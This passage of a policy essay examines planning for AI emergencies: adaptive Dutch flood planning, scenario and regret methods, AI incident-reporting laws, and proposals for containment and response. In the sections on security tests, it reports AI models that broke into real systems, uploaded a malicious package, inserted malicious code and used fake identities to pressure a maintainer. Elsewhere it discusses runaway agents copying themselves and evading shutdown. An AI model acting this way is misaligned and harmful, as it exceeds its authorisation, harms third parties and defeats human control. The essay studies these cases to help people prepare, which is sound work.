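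The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* gives the example of protecting the coast with sand, since crews can easily add more or less of it or put it somewhere else. Planners also try not to replace an old lock if they will need a pump at the same place ten years later. Some of these needs depend on known thresholds. At IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, water now drains into the sea through sluices. Once the sea has risen by about 0.4 metres, pumps will have to start taking over.

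Since 2017 a Signal Group of experts from six Dutch institutes has tracked eight indicators and reported on them every year. The group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, and in 2019 the responsible minister started a research programme on the issue. The researchers concluded that the current flood protection approach could technically cope with a rise of at least 3 metres. Officials also review the main strategies every six years.

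The second of these reviews led to a major change of course in September 2026. According to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), existing water management will not be enough, and the Dutch will have to change how they use their land. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the programme's commissioner, Co Verdaas, wants spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%. Under the new plan, the country will keep strengthening its dykes and reserve space to strengthen them again later (Deltaprogramma, 2026).

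This is fairly good evidence that signposts can get a government to question its plan before a catastrophe forces it to. It is much weaker evidence that the Dutch are safer than they would have been under a conventional plan, because we can't observe what would have happened under one. *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans, 2021) noted that ten years after the approach was introduced, little was known about how it worked in practice.

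A flexible plan can also fail in execution. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined measures that the programme had planned for 2015 to 2021 to protect the supply of fresh water. It found that nearly three quarters of them ran late and criticised the minister for giving too little direction. The delays made the measures more expensive. The sea also rises slowly enough for a review every six years to be useful, whereas a pandemic would move too fast for that.

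### Hidden weights, guessed scores and long lists

Critics can object that planners who refuse to assign probabilities often assign them anyway through their choice of scenarios. If the river town's council counts its three scenarios equally, it is treating a flood as one-third likely, and the general plan wins. If the list instead had 15 scenarios and 12 were floods, counting them equally would treat a flood as 80% likely, and the specialised plan would win narrowly. The US government's list, which was mostly terrorist attacks, made this mistake easy to make.

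Lempert and colleagues agree that any small set of scenarios is arbitrary, so they generate many and search for failures instead of taking an average. This helps, but the results still depend on the assumptions built into the computer model. Varying the severity and timing of an influenza pandemic a million times would not have revealed Britain's need for mass testing if the modellers had assumed that nobody could stop the virus. Mengesha and colleagues, who have tried capability-based planning on AI crises, suggest declaring in advance how the scenarios will differ, so that others can at least see the bias.

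Minimax regret avoids the problem of counting, because ten more floods identical to the first would not change any plan's largest regret. But a single extreme scenario can decide the result. If we added a fourth emergency with losses of 10 for the specialised plan, 80 for the general plan and 65 for the mix, the specialised plan would become the one with the smallest maximum regret, even if everyone thought the chance of that emergency was one in a million. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this fault and suggest identifying which futures most affect the result, then discussing whether those should have so much influence. This is sensible, but it brings judgements about likelihood back in.

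The scores are also guesses. If the mix led to losses of 66 in a wildfire instead of 60, its largest regret would be 21, and the general plan would have the smaller one. Davis suggests repeating the scoring from several respectable points of view to see which conclusions stay the same. For the town, the mix and the general plan are too close to choose between. The case against the specialised plan is much stronger, since on regret it would beat the mix only if the council had overestimated its losses in both a wildfire and a chemical leak by about half.

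A stranger problem is that regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a salesman offers the council a fire-only plan, with losses of 90 in a flood, 20 in a wildfire and 95 in a chemical leak. Nobody wants it, but it lowers the best possible loss in a wildfire from 45 to 20. The largest regret rises to 40 for the mix but only to 25 for the general plan, so a council that minimizes its largest regret should now switch from the mix to the general plan. Defenders can reply that the search for new options is deliberate, and that the salesman has shown how much better the town could do in a fire. That is useful to know, but it is a poor reason to switch between two other plans. Regret is best used alongside expected losses, which do not have this flaw.

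Finally, a planner who considers enough scenarios can end up with a long list of desirable capabilities and no idea which to buy first. Davis replies that the list need not be complete, because organisations will develop many capabilities without being told to, as the Air Force does with control of the air. Senior officials can concentrate on the important gaps that nobody else is likely to fill, and compare what each extra dollar would buy. In Davis's invented figures, a package of small bombs costs $50 million and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters costs $600 million. Both raise the overall score from 5 to 6.2, and they score the same in every category, so the bombs are the better purchase however officials weight the categories.

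Most real choices are less clear, and Davis admits that there is no rigorous way to trade one mission off against another. But a rough comparison is sometimes enough. Between 1979 and 1981, American defense secretaries funded a force that could deploy quickly to the Persian Gulf, where the United States had almost no military capability. They did so without a detailed formal comparison. NATO had the equivalent of about 40 divisions, but opponents claimed that shifting two or three away from Europe would lose a war there, and they could produce model runs to support this. Davis, drawing on personal experience, traces the capabilities used in the 1991 Gulf War to those decisions. This is a single, favourable case, but the gap in the Gulf was so large that more precise scores would probably not have changed the decision.

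## Which emergencies current AI crisis plans expect

AI crisis bodies are government, international or company units with a role in detecting or responding to an AI emergency. Several governments now have them. Most of these bodies either test AI models before release or receive reports when something goes wrong, and few respond to emergencies directly, as a fire service does. Their founding documents and legal definitions mention two main kinds of emergency. One is misuse, in which people use AI to attack computer networks or make weapons. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and is hard to stop.

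### Institutes that test models

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science department, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and companies let it test leading models before release. Its priorities are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. It also studies whether models can copy themselves or evade control, so its remit covers both kinds of emergency. But it does research to inform governments, and another organisation would have to run the response to an emergency.

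The American counterpart started with a narrower list. When the U.S. Department of Commerce relaunched the body in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples concern misuse. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a testing taskforce in which the centre also works with defence, energy, health and intelligence officials.

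The centre depends on companies' cooperation. It has signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In June 2026 a presidential order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Another order and an industry accord followed on 29 September, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

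The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre's work has also widened and, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, now includes practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate very advanced models.

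The British and American bodies belong to an international network that ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched in November 2024. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network has no emergency staff and no power to give orders.

### What counts as an incident in law

Laws are more specific than institutes' remits, because a company has to know when it must report. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws.

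| Rule | Event that sets off a report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Duty in force since August 2025; the Code is one voluntary way of meeting it |
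| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or medicine | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days | Applies from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| China's guidelines for generative AI services | Ten categories of security incident, at four levels of severity | Depends on severity | Guidance, final since September 2025 |

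Mengesha and colleagues give the date for Article 73. That date may have little effect for now, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

The EU defines an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has it. The Code names four risks that companies must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also define at least one capability level that no current model has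 reached and estimate when they might pass it, to give authorities some warning.

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold in computing power goes out of date as companies learn to train equally capable models with less. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of three ways:

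- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

California covers loss of control explicitly, but a developer must report it as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise the developer must report only if the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are stolen or altered and somebody is hurt, if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

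New York's law will require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from misuse and loss of control. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that generally only Congress can override such laws.

China comes closest to treating AI emergencies like other disasters. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. The guidelines for generative AI cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery, the same four phases that Chinese law uses for natural disasters. They recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. In 2025, a separate, non-binding framework added a principle of preventing loss of control. Zhang and colleagues still judge that China's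 measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They also argue that developers should have to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which implies that the Chinese system lacks them.

### AI in Britain's risk register

Britain divides national risks into acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks, which slowly damage the economy, security or way of life. The UK government's 2026 guide lists AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials assess chronic risks differently from acute ones, using a method set out in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025.

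Mengesha and colleagues argue that the register misses novel AI emergencies, partly because officials exclude emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit is out of date. A House of Lords committee described it in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), but the 2026 guide keeps it only for malicious risks and uses five years for the rest. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published the same day as the register, also refers to the next "two to five years".

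The two windows could put the same AI emergency in different bands of the register, depending on whether it was an accident or an attack. Suppose officials put the chance of an AI system crippling a payment network at 2% a year. If the system did this by accident, the chance over five years would be about 9.6%, which falls in band 4. If a criminal directed it, the chance over two years would be about 4%, which falls in band 3. In a real emergency, officials might not know for days which of these had happened.

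It is unclear whether officials still use the likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000, but the floor probably matters little here, because a 2% annual chance is 2,000 times higher. Anyone who takes loss of control seriously enough to plan for it would put the chance well above the floor.

Classifying AI as a chronic risk does more to keep it out of emergency planning. Officials use the reasonable worst-case scenarios for acute risks to judge how well prepared the country is. In 2026 they assessed 23 response capabilities this way and, for the first time, had a dedicated team look for weaknesses in the assessment. But if no scenario involves an AI system that its owner can't stop, the assessment is unlikely to show whether anyone could, for example, get a cloud company to shut down the computers running it.

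Government departments responsible for acute risks must show how AI could make those risks worse, and the risk register has entries for cyberattacks, disruption to data centres and a widespread digital failure like the global IT outage of July 2024. A hospital that loses power needs the same generators whether a storm or an AI system cut the supply. This approach covers the consequences reasonably well, but it is incomplete because an AI system, unlike a storm, might not stop by itself.

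In February 2026 an MP asked for loss of control to be included in the next register. The Cabinet Office minister replied that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked how the department defined the term and whether others shared the definition, its minister described the government's research but gave no definition (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Without a shared definition, two departments could disagree about whether an emergency had begun and which of them should lead.

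The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to use several scenarios for each one, and expects to make changes from 2027.

### The cyberattack that executives expect

AI companies seem to have settled on a more definite scenario than governments have. In October 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expected a large AI disaster. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

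The scenario specifies the damage but leaves the cause open. The attacker could be a criminal using an available model, or a group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that had escaped from a company's internal tests. The scenario is therefore broader than Britain's influenza scenario, which specified both the cause and the effect.

However, much of the planning concerns politics. Executives expect a public and political revolt after a disaster, and according to Curi they are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that follow. That could produce better laws, but it would not restore the water supply. Companies that sell cyber defence also benefit if everyone expects a cyberattack. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The article relies heavily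 on unnamed insiders, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry talk about than of what their emergency teams can do.

The expectation is still reasonable. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial firms in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. If one person did this with widely available software, a larger attack is easy to imagine.

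### Break-ins during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported.

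Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that during the British institute's own tests, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agents also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

Testers had been preparing for misuse. They gave each model hacking tasks to find out how much damage a criminal could do with it, but the tests themselves caused the damage. This was the reverse of the American false alarm of November 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on live screens.

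These were small failures of control, since the models went beyond what anyone had authorised, but the testers could still stop them. Few of the reporting rules seem to fit. Nobody is known to have been hurt, which rules out most of California's definition, and Anthropic found no deception in its four cases. In the British incident, the model used fake identities to deceive an outsider, not the developer. The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, if the breaches were serious enough. Most of what the public learned came from the organisations that had run the tests, which also had to devise the repairs. In October the AI Security Institute described how it had changed its test security and what work remained.

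### The PHP flaws and the weakened cryptography

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

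This was close to the event that executives expected, but the response was mostly ordinary cybersecurity. Researchers reported the flaws privately, developers wrote the fixes and website owners installed them, as they had done for decades. None of the AI reporting laws clearly applied, because no model had malfunctioned or caused harm. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others also improvised by temporarily limiting access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). It is hard to say how much these measures helped, since nobody knows how many attackers were ready.

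On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or reveal the companies' methods, and it describes the danger to the public as not immediate. The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a US briefing, that the discovery was new and valid.

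Governments had a plan for weakened cryptography, but they had written it for quantum computers, which officials had feared since the 2010s would one day break common forms of encryption. The United States published replacement standards in 2024 and aimed to move most federal systems to them by 2035. The companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these standards, so network owners can follow the existing plan on a shorter timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

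This is the clearest case in 2026 of a capability that worked for an event its planners had not imagined, as the earthquake-resistant building at Fukushima Daiichi did after the tsunami. The 2026 response also took some luck. If the models had found weaknesses in the replacement standards too, there would have been nothing ready to switch to. The disclosure seems to have been improvised. None of the reporting duties in the table clearly covers a dangerous mathematical discovery that has not yet harmed anyone, and the arrangement depended on two companies choosing to tell the government first.

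### Fixation or sensible priorities

Critics can fairly argue that these bodies are repeating Britain's mistake with influenza. The American centre's founding remit lists only misuse, and executives imagine a cyberattack. British emergency planners have cyber scenarios, but their public register has none for loss of control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, also ranks misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It leaves catastrophic risks such as loss of control for "forward-looking assessment", because their triggers are poorly understood.

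The focus on misuse and cyberattacks can be defended on the grounds that both are already happening, and governments should usually prepare first for what is most likely. The EU Code, both American state laws, China's framework and the British institute's research programme also include loss of control. Because the laws treat it as a possible catastrophe, AI officials have mostly avoided the error of British planners before 2020, who expected outbreaks of emerging diseases to be small.

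Preparing for cyberattacks would also help in many loss-of-control emergencies. An AI system that escaped would probably need to break into computers, steal passwords or rent servers, and security teams already look for these activities. This preparation would help less with stopping the cause. If a criminal is misusing a model, the developer can close the account and help investigators. But if the model is acting by itself inside the developer's systems, officials may have to rely on the company whose controls have just failed, unless they have the legal power and skill to step in themselves.

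Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure this difference by rating government capabilities against a library of AI scenarios. They judged that in biological and cyber emergencies, a competent government could improvise several of the necessary capabilities from existing institutions. Loss of control was harder, and some of those scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12. The evidence is thin, since they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and at most two people rated each, and they warn readers not to take the particular results too seriously. But the pattern is plausible, because governments have dealt with hackers and epidemics for decades and have never had to shut down an AI system that resisted or whose owner objected.

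So far, the evidence supports the defenders more on priorities than on readiness. In writing about loss of control, governments have mostly told companies to test for it, publish plans for it and report it. They have written much less about what officials would do after receiving a report. The World Internet Conference report examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It found especially clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. These gaps would also slow the response to a cyberattack, so they reflect a general lack of preparation more than a fixation on one scenario.

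## How AI crisis bodies can depend less on one scenario

A government can work out what most AI emergencies would require of it even if it has no settled view of what the next one will be. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a trial of capability-based planning that attempted this.

### Rating capabilities against 28 emergencies

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, biological attacks with AI, cyberattacks with AI, and power concentration, in which AI helps a small group take or keep power. For each class they picked three features, each with two opposite values, and looked for published scenarios to fit the eight combinations. The cyber scenarios, for example, varied in whether anybody intended the harm, whether few or many people had the technology, and whether the AI system acted alone or needed a person's approval. So the team had to look for an unintended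 attack by an autonomous system as well as the criminal attack that most people think of first. They ended up with 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers).

They described each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model or the computers it runs on, and listed 65. For each capability in each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
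- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also scored, from one to three, how much the capability would help and how much harm its use would do.

A government can then apply any decision rule it prefers to the same ratings. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least somewhat without doing severe harm. Another counts those in which it helps and has no substitute. "Institutional mobilisation" (roughly, getting the right organisations to act) and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only the scenarios in which a capability could change the course of the crisis. Mobilisation could do this in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed AI system, the highest share. Coordination therefore seems useful in almost every scenario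 but rarely sufficient to end an emergency.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of those. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The team also measured the gap between the capabilities scenarios needed and those a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks.

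This pilot can prove very little. Ratings for the other 52 capabilities could change the ranking. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team kept the more severe one, which probably made the demands look heavier. The agreement between decision rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all but one of the rules set the same minimum score for effectiveness, and the exception produced a different order. "Institutional mobilisation" may rank high partly because it is so broad that almost any emergency would involve it.

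The trial does show that a small team can carry out the method. Even without better evidence, governments should follow the trial's recommendation to decide now which organisation will lead in each type of AI crisis, because doing so would take little effort.

### Six design choices

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left out the question of when a government should act. The historical cases are more helpful on this.

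Triggers should depend on effects that officials can observe, as reactor procedures have since Three Mile Island. "Unexplained commands are spreading between two power companies" is a better trigger than "an AI system has escaped", because a duty officer can check it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its criteria for raising an alarm, partly because officials can rarely determine it early. It points out that international health rules apply to an outbreak whether or not somebody caused it deliberately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including "scheming", in which a system hides its goals. Developers should test for scheming, but it makes a poor emergency trigger because a system that schemes well will appear normal.

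*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests another way to avoid listing harms in advance. Developers would write down their claims about why a model is safe to release. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. This could catch an event nobody had imagined, but only if it weakened a claim the developer had made.

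A body also needs several levels of response and a way to stand down. Britain had no way to stand down in 2009, when it signed a vaccine contract it could not cancel. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three levels of response to loss of control. The lowest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and the highest includes shutting down power supplies. Gruetzemacher wants officials to remove the threat before they relax containment, because hidden copies of an AI system could otherwise restart. This is sound advice, but nobody can prove that no copy remains, so measures should lapse on a fixed date unless somebody makes the case for renewing them.

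Drastic action should require confirmation from two independent sources, just as nuclear warning systems use two types of sensor. A developer's activity logs and a cloud company's traffic records would be a reasonable pair. Two screens showing the same logs would not be independent sources, as the simulated attack of November 1979 demonstrated. Mengesha notes that false alarms also create pressure to relax standards. One source should be enough for a step that officials can reverse within an hour.

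The body should also look beyond the companies it regulates, because nuclear safeguards, which monitored governments, failed to detect A.Q. Khan's suppliers. Most AI reporting duties fall on large developers, but a criminal could alter a freely available model and run it on rented computers. In one case that Gomez and colleagues studied, intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered a series of Russian influence operations that used AI. The team concluded that pooling every AI developer's data would not have uncovered them. An AI crisis body therefore needs contacts among cloud companies, banks, police and independent security researchers.

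Money and legal authority should be in place before a crisis. Redirecting existing money helped Congress respond quickly to the Soviet collapse, but it later delayed the programme. An AI body would do better with a small reserve of its own and contracts already signed with outside specialists.

Finally, exercise organisers should not tell participants what the scenario is. Participants in Exercise Cygnus knew that they were facing influenza, so they never had to identify the disease. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) credits countries for any exercise with an AI scenario held since 2024, so a government could meet that standard by rehearsing the same cyberattack every year.

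### One set of signs, three possible causes

RAND has run an exercise of the kind that AI bodies need. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with about 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former US officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible, but in the second half they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

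The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare to confront it around Taiwan. If the cause was a runaway agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Because these plans were incompatible, players wanted better ways to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These are players' opinions, and the sessions did not test whether the steps would work, but they do show how much a response can depend on information that is not yet available.

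The same problem could arise on a smaller scale. Suppose card payments start failing in two cities at 3 a.m. The payment company's engineers find administrator accounts that nobody recognises, commands arriving faster than a person could type, and a sudden jump in the computing power the company is renting. One of the AI agents that maintain the company's network may have installed a faulty update and be retrying it endlessly, which would make this an ordinary outage. A criminal may have stolen a password and be using AI tools to break in further. Or an agent may have created the accounts for itself and be copying itself onto the rented machines.

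The engineers can do several useful things before they know which it is.

| First action | In an outage | In a criminal attack | With a runaway agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the affected part of the network | Keeps the fault from spreading | Keeps the intruder from going further | Makes copying harder |
| Suspend automated accounts and replace passwords | Stops the retries | Locks out the thief | Removes the agent's access |
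| Save logs and copies of the machines before restarting them | Helps to find the fault | Preserves evidence | Shows where the agent has been |
| Phone the AI developer, the cloud company and other payment firms on a separate line | Shows who else has the update | Finds other victims | Finds other copies |
| Switch shops to offline payments and cash | Keeps trade going | Keeps trade going | Keeps trade going |

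Other actions should wait. Wiping every machine would destroy the evidence, and a copy of the agent elsewhere could return to them. Blaming a foreign government would be hard to take back.

Suppose the engineers think an outage is 90% likely, a criminal 8% and a runaway agent 2%. Cutting off part of the network costs £2 million whatever the cause, and prevents £50 million of damage from a criminal or £1 billion from a runaway agent. On average it prevents £24 million of damage (0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 1,000). Even a manager who thinks runaway agents are impossible should do it, because it prevents an average of £4 million of damage from criminals alone. Officials who disagree about the risk of loss of control can therefore still agree on what to do in the first hour. But if shutting down the cloud company's whole region would cost £500 million and prevent the same damage, it would be worth doing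 only if the chance of a runaway agent were close to one in two.

These steps need preparation. The engineers have to know which parts of the network they can cut off without making an outage worse, and the players in RAND's exercise did not know this about their country's infrastructure. Someone also has to test the separate phone line beforehand.

### What current proposals would add

Most published proposals deal with one part of the problem. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) cover one threat, loss of control, from detection to containment. They found no shared definition of it and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommend agreeing on both, tracking large amounts of computing power, protecting employees who report dangers, and practising the procedures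 regularly. They also warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. The report is a good guide to the threat governments are least ready for, but officials who used it alone would first have to recognise that they were facing that threat.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concentrated on legal powers. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre's September 2025 report examined how ready Britain was for AI security incidents, including disruption to infrastructure and malicious use. TIME reports that the centre wants officials to have the power to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to AI models in an emergency. A co-author argued that laws 20 or 50 years old were never meant for this technology. A strength of these powers is that they would be useful in several kinds of emergency, but they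 would do less against a model that people have already downloaded or whose developer is beyond the reach of British law.

Gomez and colleagues asked when an incident should reach other governments. Their eight criteria sort incidents into those that need an international response, those that merit only an alert, and those that need neither. Three events call for an immediate response even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The precedent is the rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox to WHO.

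The team then tried the criteria on ten incidents, some real and some structured variations on real ones. Five needed an international response, two needed an alert and three needed neither. The team also used the criteria to look for gaps in existing law. California's law and the EU AI Act mostly require companies to report an incident only if it has caused harm, but a developer that discovers a theft of its weights may never learn what the thieves did with them. Both laws also treat each incident separately. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image might look minor, but together they did severe harm. EU financial rules already require banks to add up computer failures that share a cause. For continuous harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, the team suggests raising an alarm when the rate changes abnormally.

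Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and the same team chose them, wrote the criteria and judged the results. The order of the questions is also a problem, because the first is whether AI helped to cause the incident, and in the payments example that answer might take days. The team discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Truby's approach in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* is better, because it includes cases where AI is only suspected in the definition of an AI emergency. Truby expects the first signs to look like an ordinary outage or security failure.

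Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) focus more on what governments could agree on after a crisis in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, and concluded that governments do best when they can use existing institutions and expert networks. They recommend giving AI institutes formal crisis roles and funding for them, forming teams of experts from allied countries, and drafting agreements in advance. For example, an American-led draft agreement to phase down certain refrigerant gases was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016. Three crises are a small sample, but the advice is practical because cybersecurity agencies already have contacts that an AI institute would take years to build.

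Members of existing networks still need to know what the others will do. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their planned responses to the same scenarios. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, such as a hospital whose backup plan relies on a cloud service that its provider intends to switch off. Companies may resist because a published plan limits what they can do later.

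These proposals complement each other fairly well. Chatham House's networks could spread the warning, the criteria from Gomez and colleagues could help decide who receives it, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's powers could make companies cooperate. RAND's containment work would matter if the cause were a runaway system.

### Specialised tools, abuse of power and small staffs

General preparation will not be enough for every AI threat. Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and hostile systems need different treatment. When automated systems push each other into a spiral, a circuit breaker that cuts the connection may end it, as a trading halt does on a stock exchange. A system that resists control could adapt to each countermeasure, so officials would need a planned series of stronger ones. In the trial by Mengesha and colleagues, some containment tools were needed only in the worst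 scenarios.

AI crisis bodies should keep ready a short list of specialised resources that, like smallpox vaccine, nobody could produce in time. The list should probably include a tested way to have a cloud company switch off particular computers, and experts who can examine an unfamiliar model within hours. General measures are still worth having because they are useful more often. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for resilience, which is useful whether AI development goes well or badly.

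Emergency powers are a more serious worry. The New World reports that Britain's wartime government issued about 377 decrees with almost no oversight by judges, restricting speech, movement, strikes and jury trials. Players in two of RAND's sessions discussed the danger to civil rights of building shutdown switches into many products. A government able to switch off any AI system could also use that power against its opponents, which would add to the risk of power concentration, one of the four threats in the trial.

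Wilkinson and colleagues want such powers to start only under conditions defined in advance, with transparency and limits set by courts. These safeguards help, though a judge may be too slow for the first night of an emergency, and a government can stretch a definition. A reasonable compromise would let officials order narrow, reversible steps for perhaps 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a court extended it. Orders to preserve evidence could be easier to obtain than orders to shut something down, because misusing them does less damage. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 shows that a government can hold broad emergency powers for a long time without using them, but nobody knows how well those powers would work.

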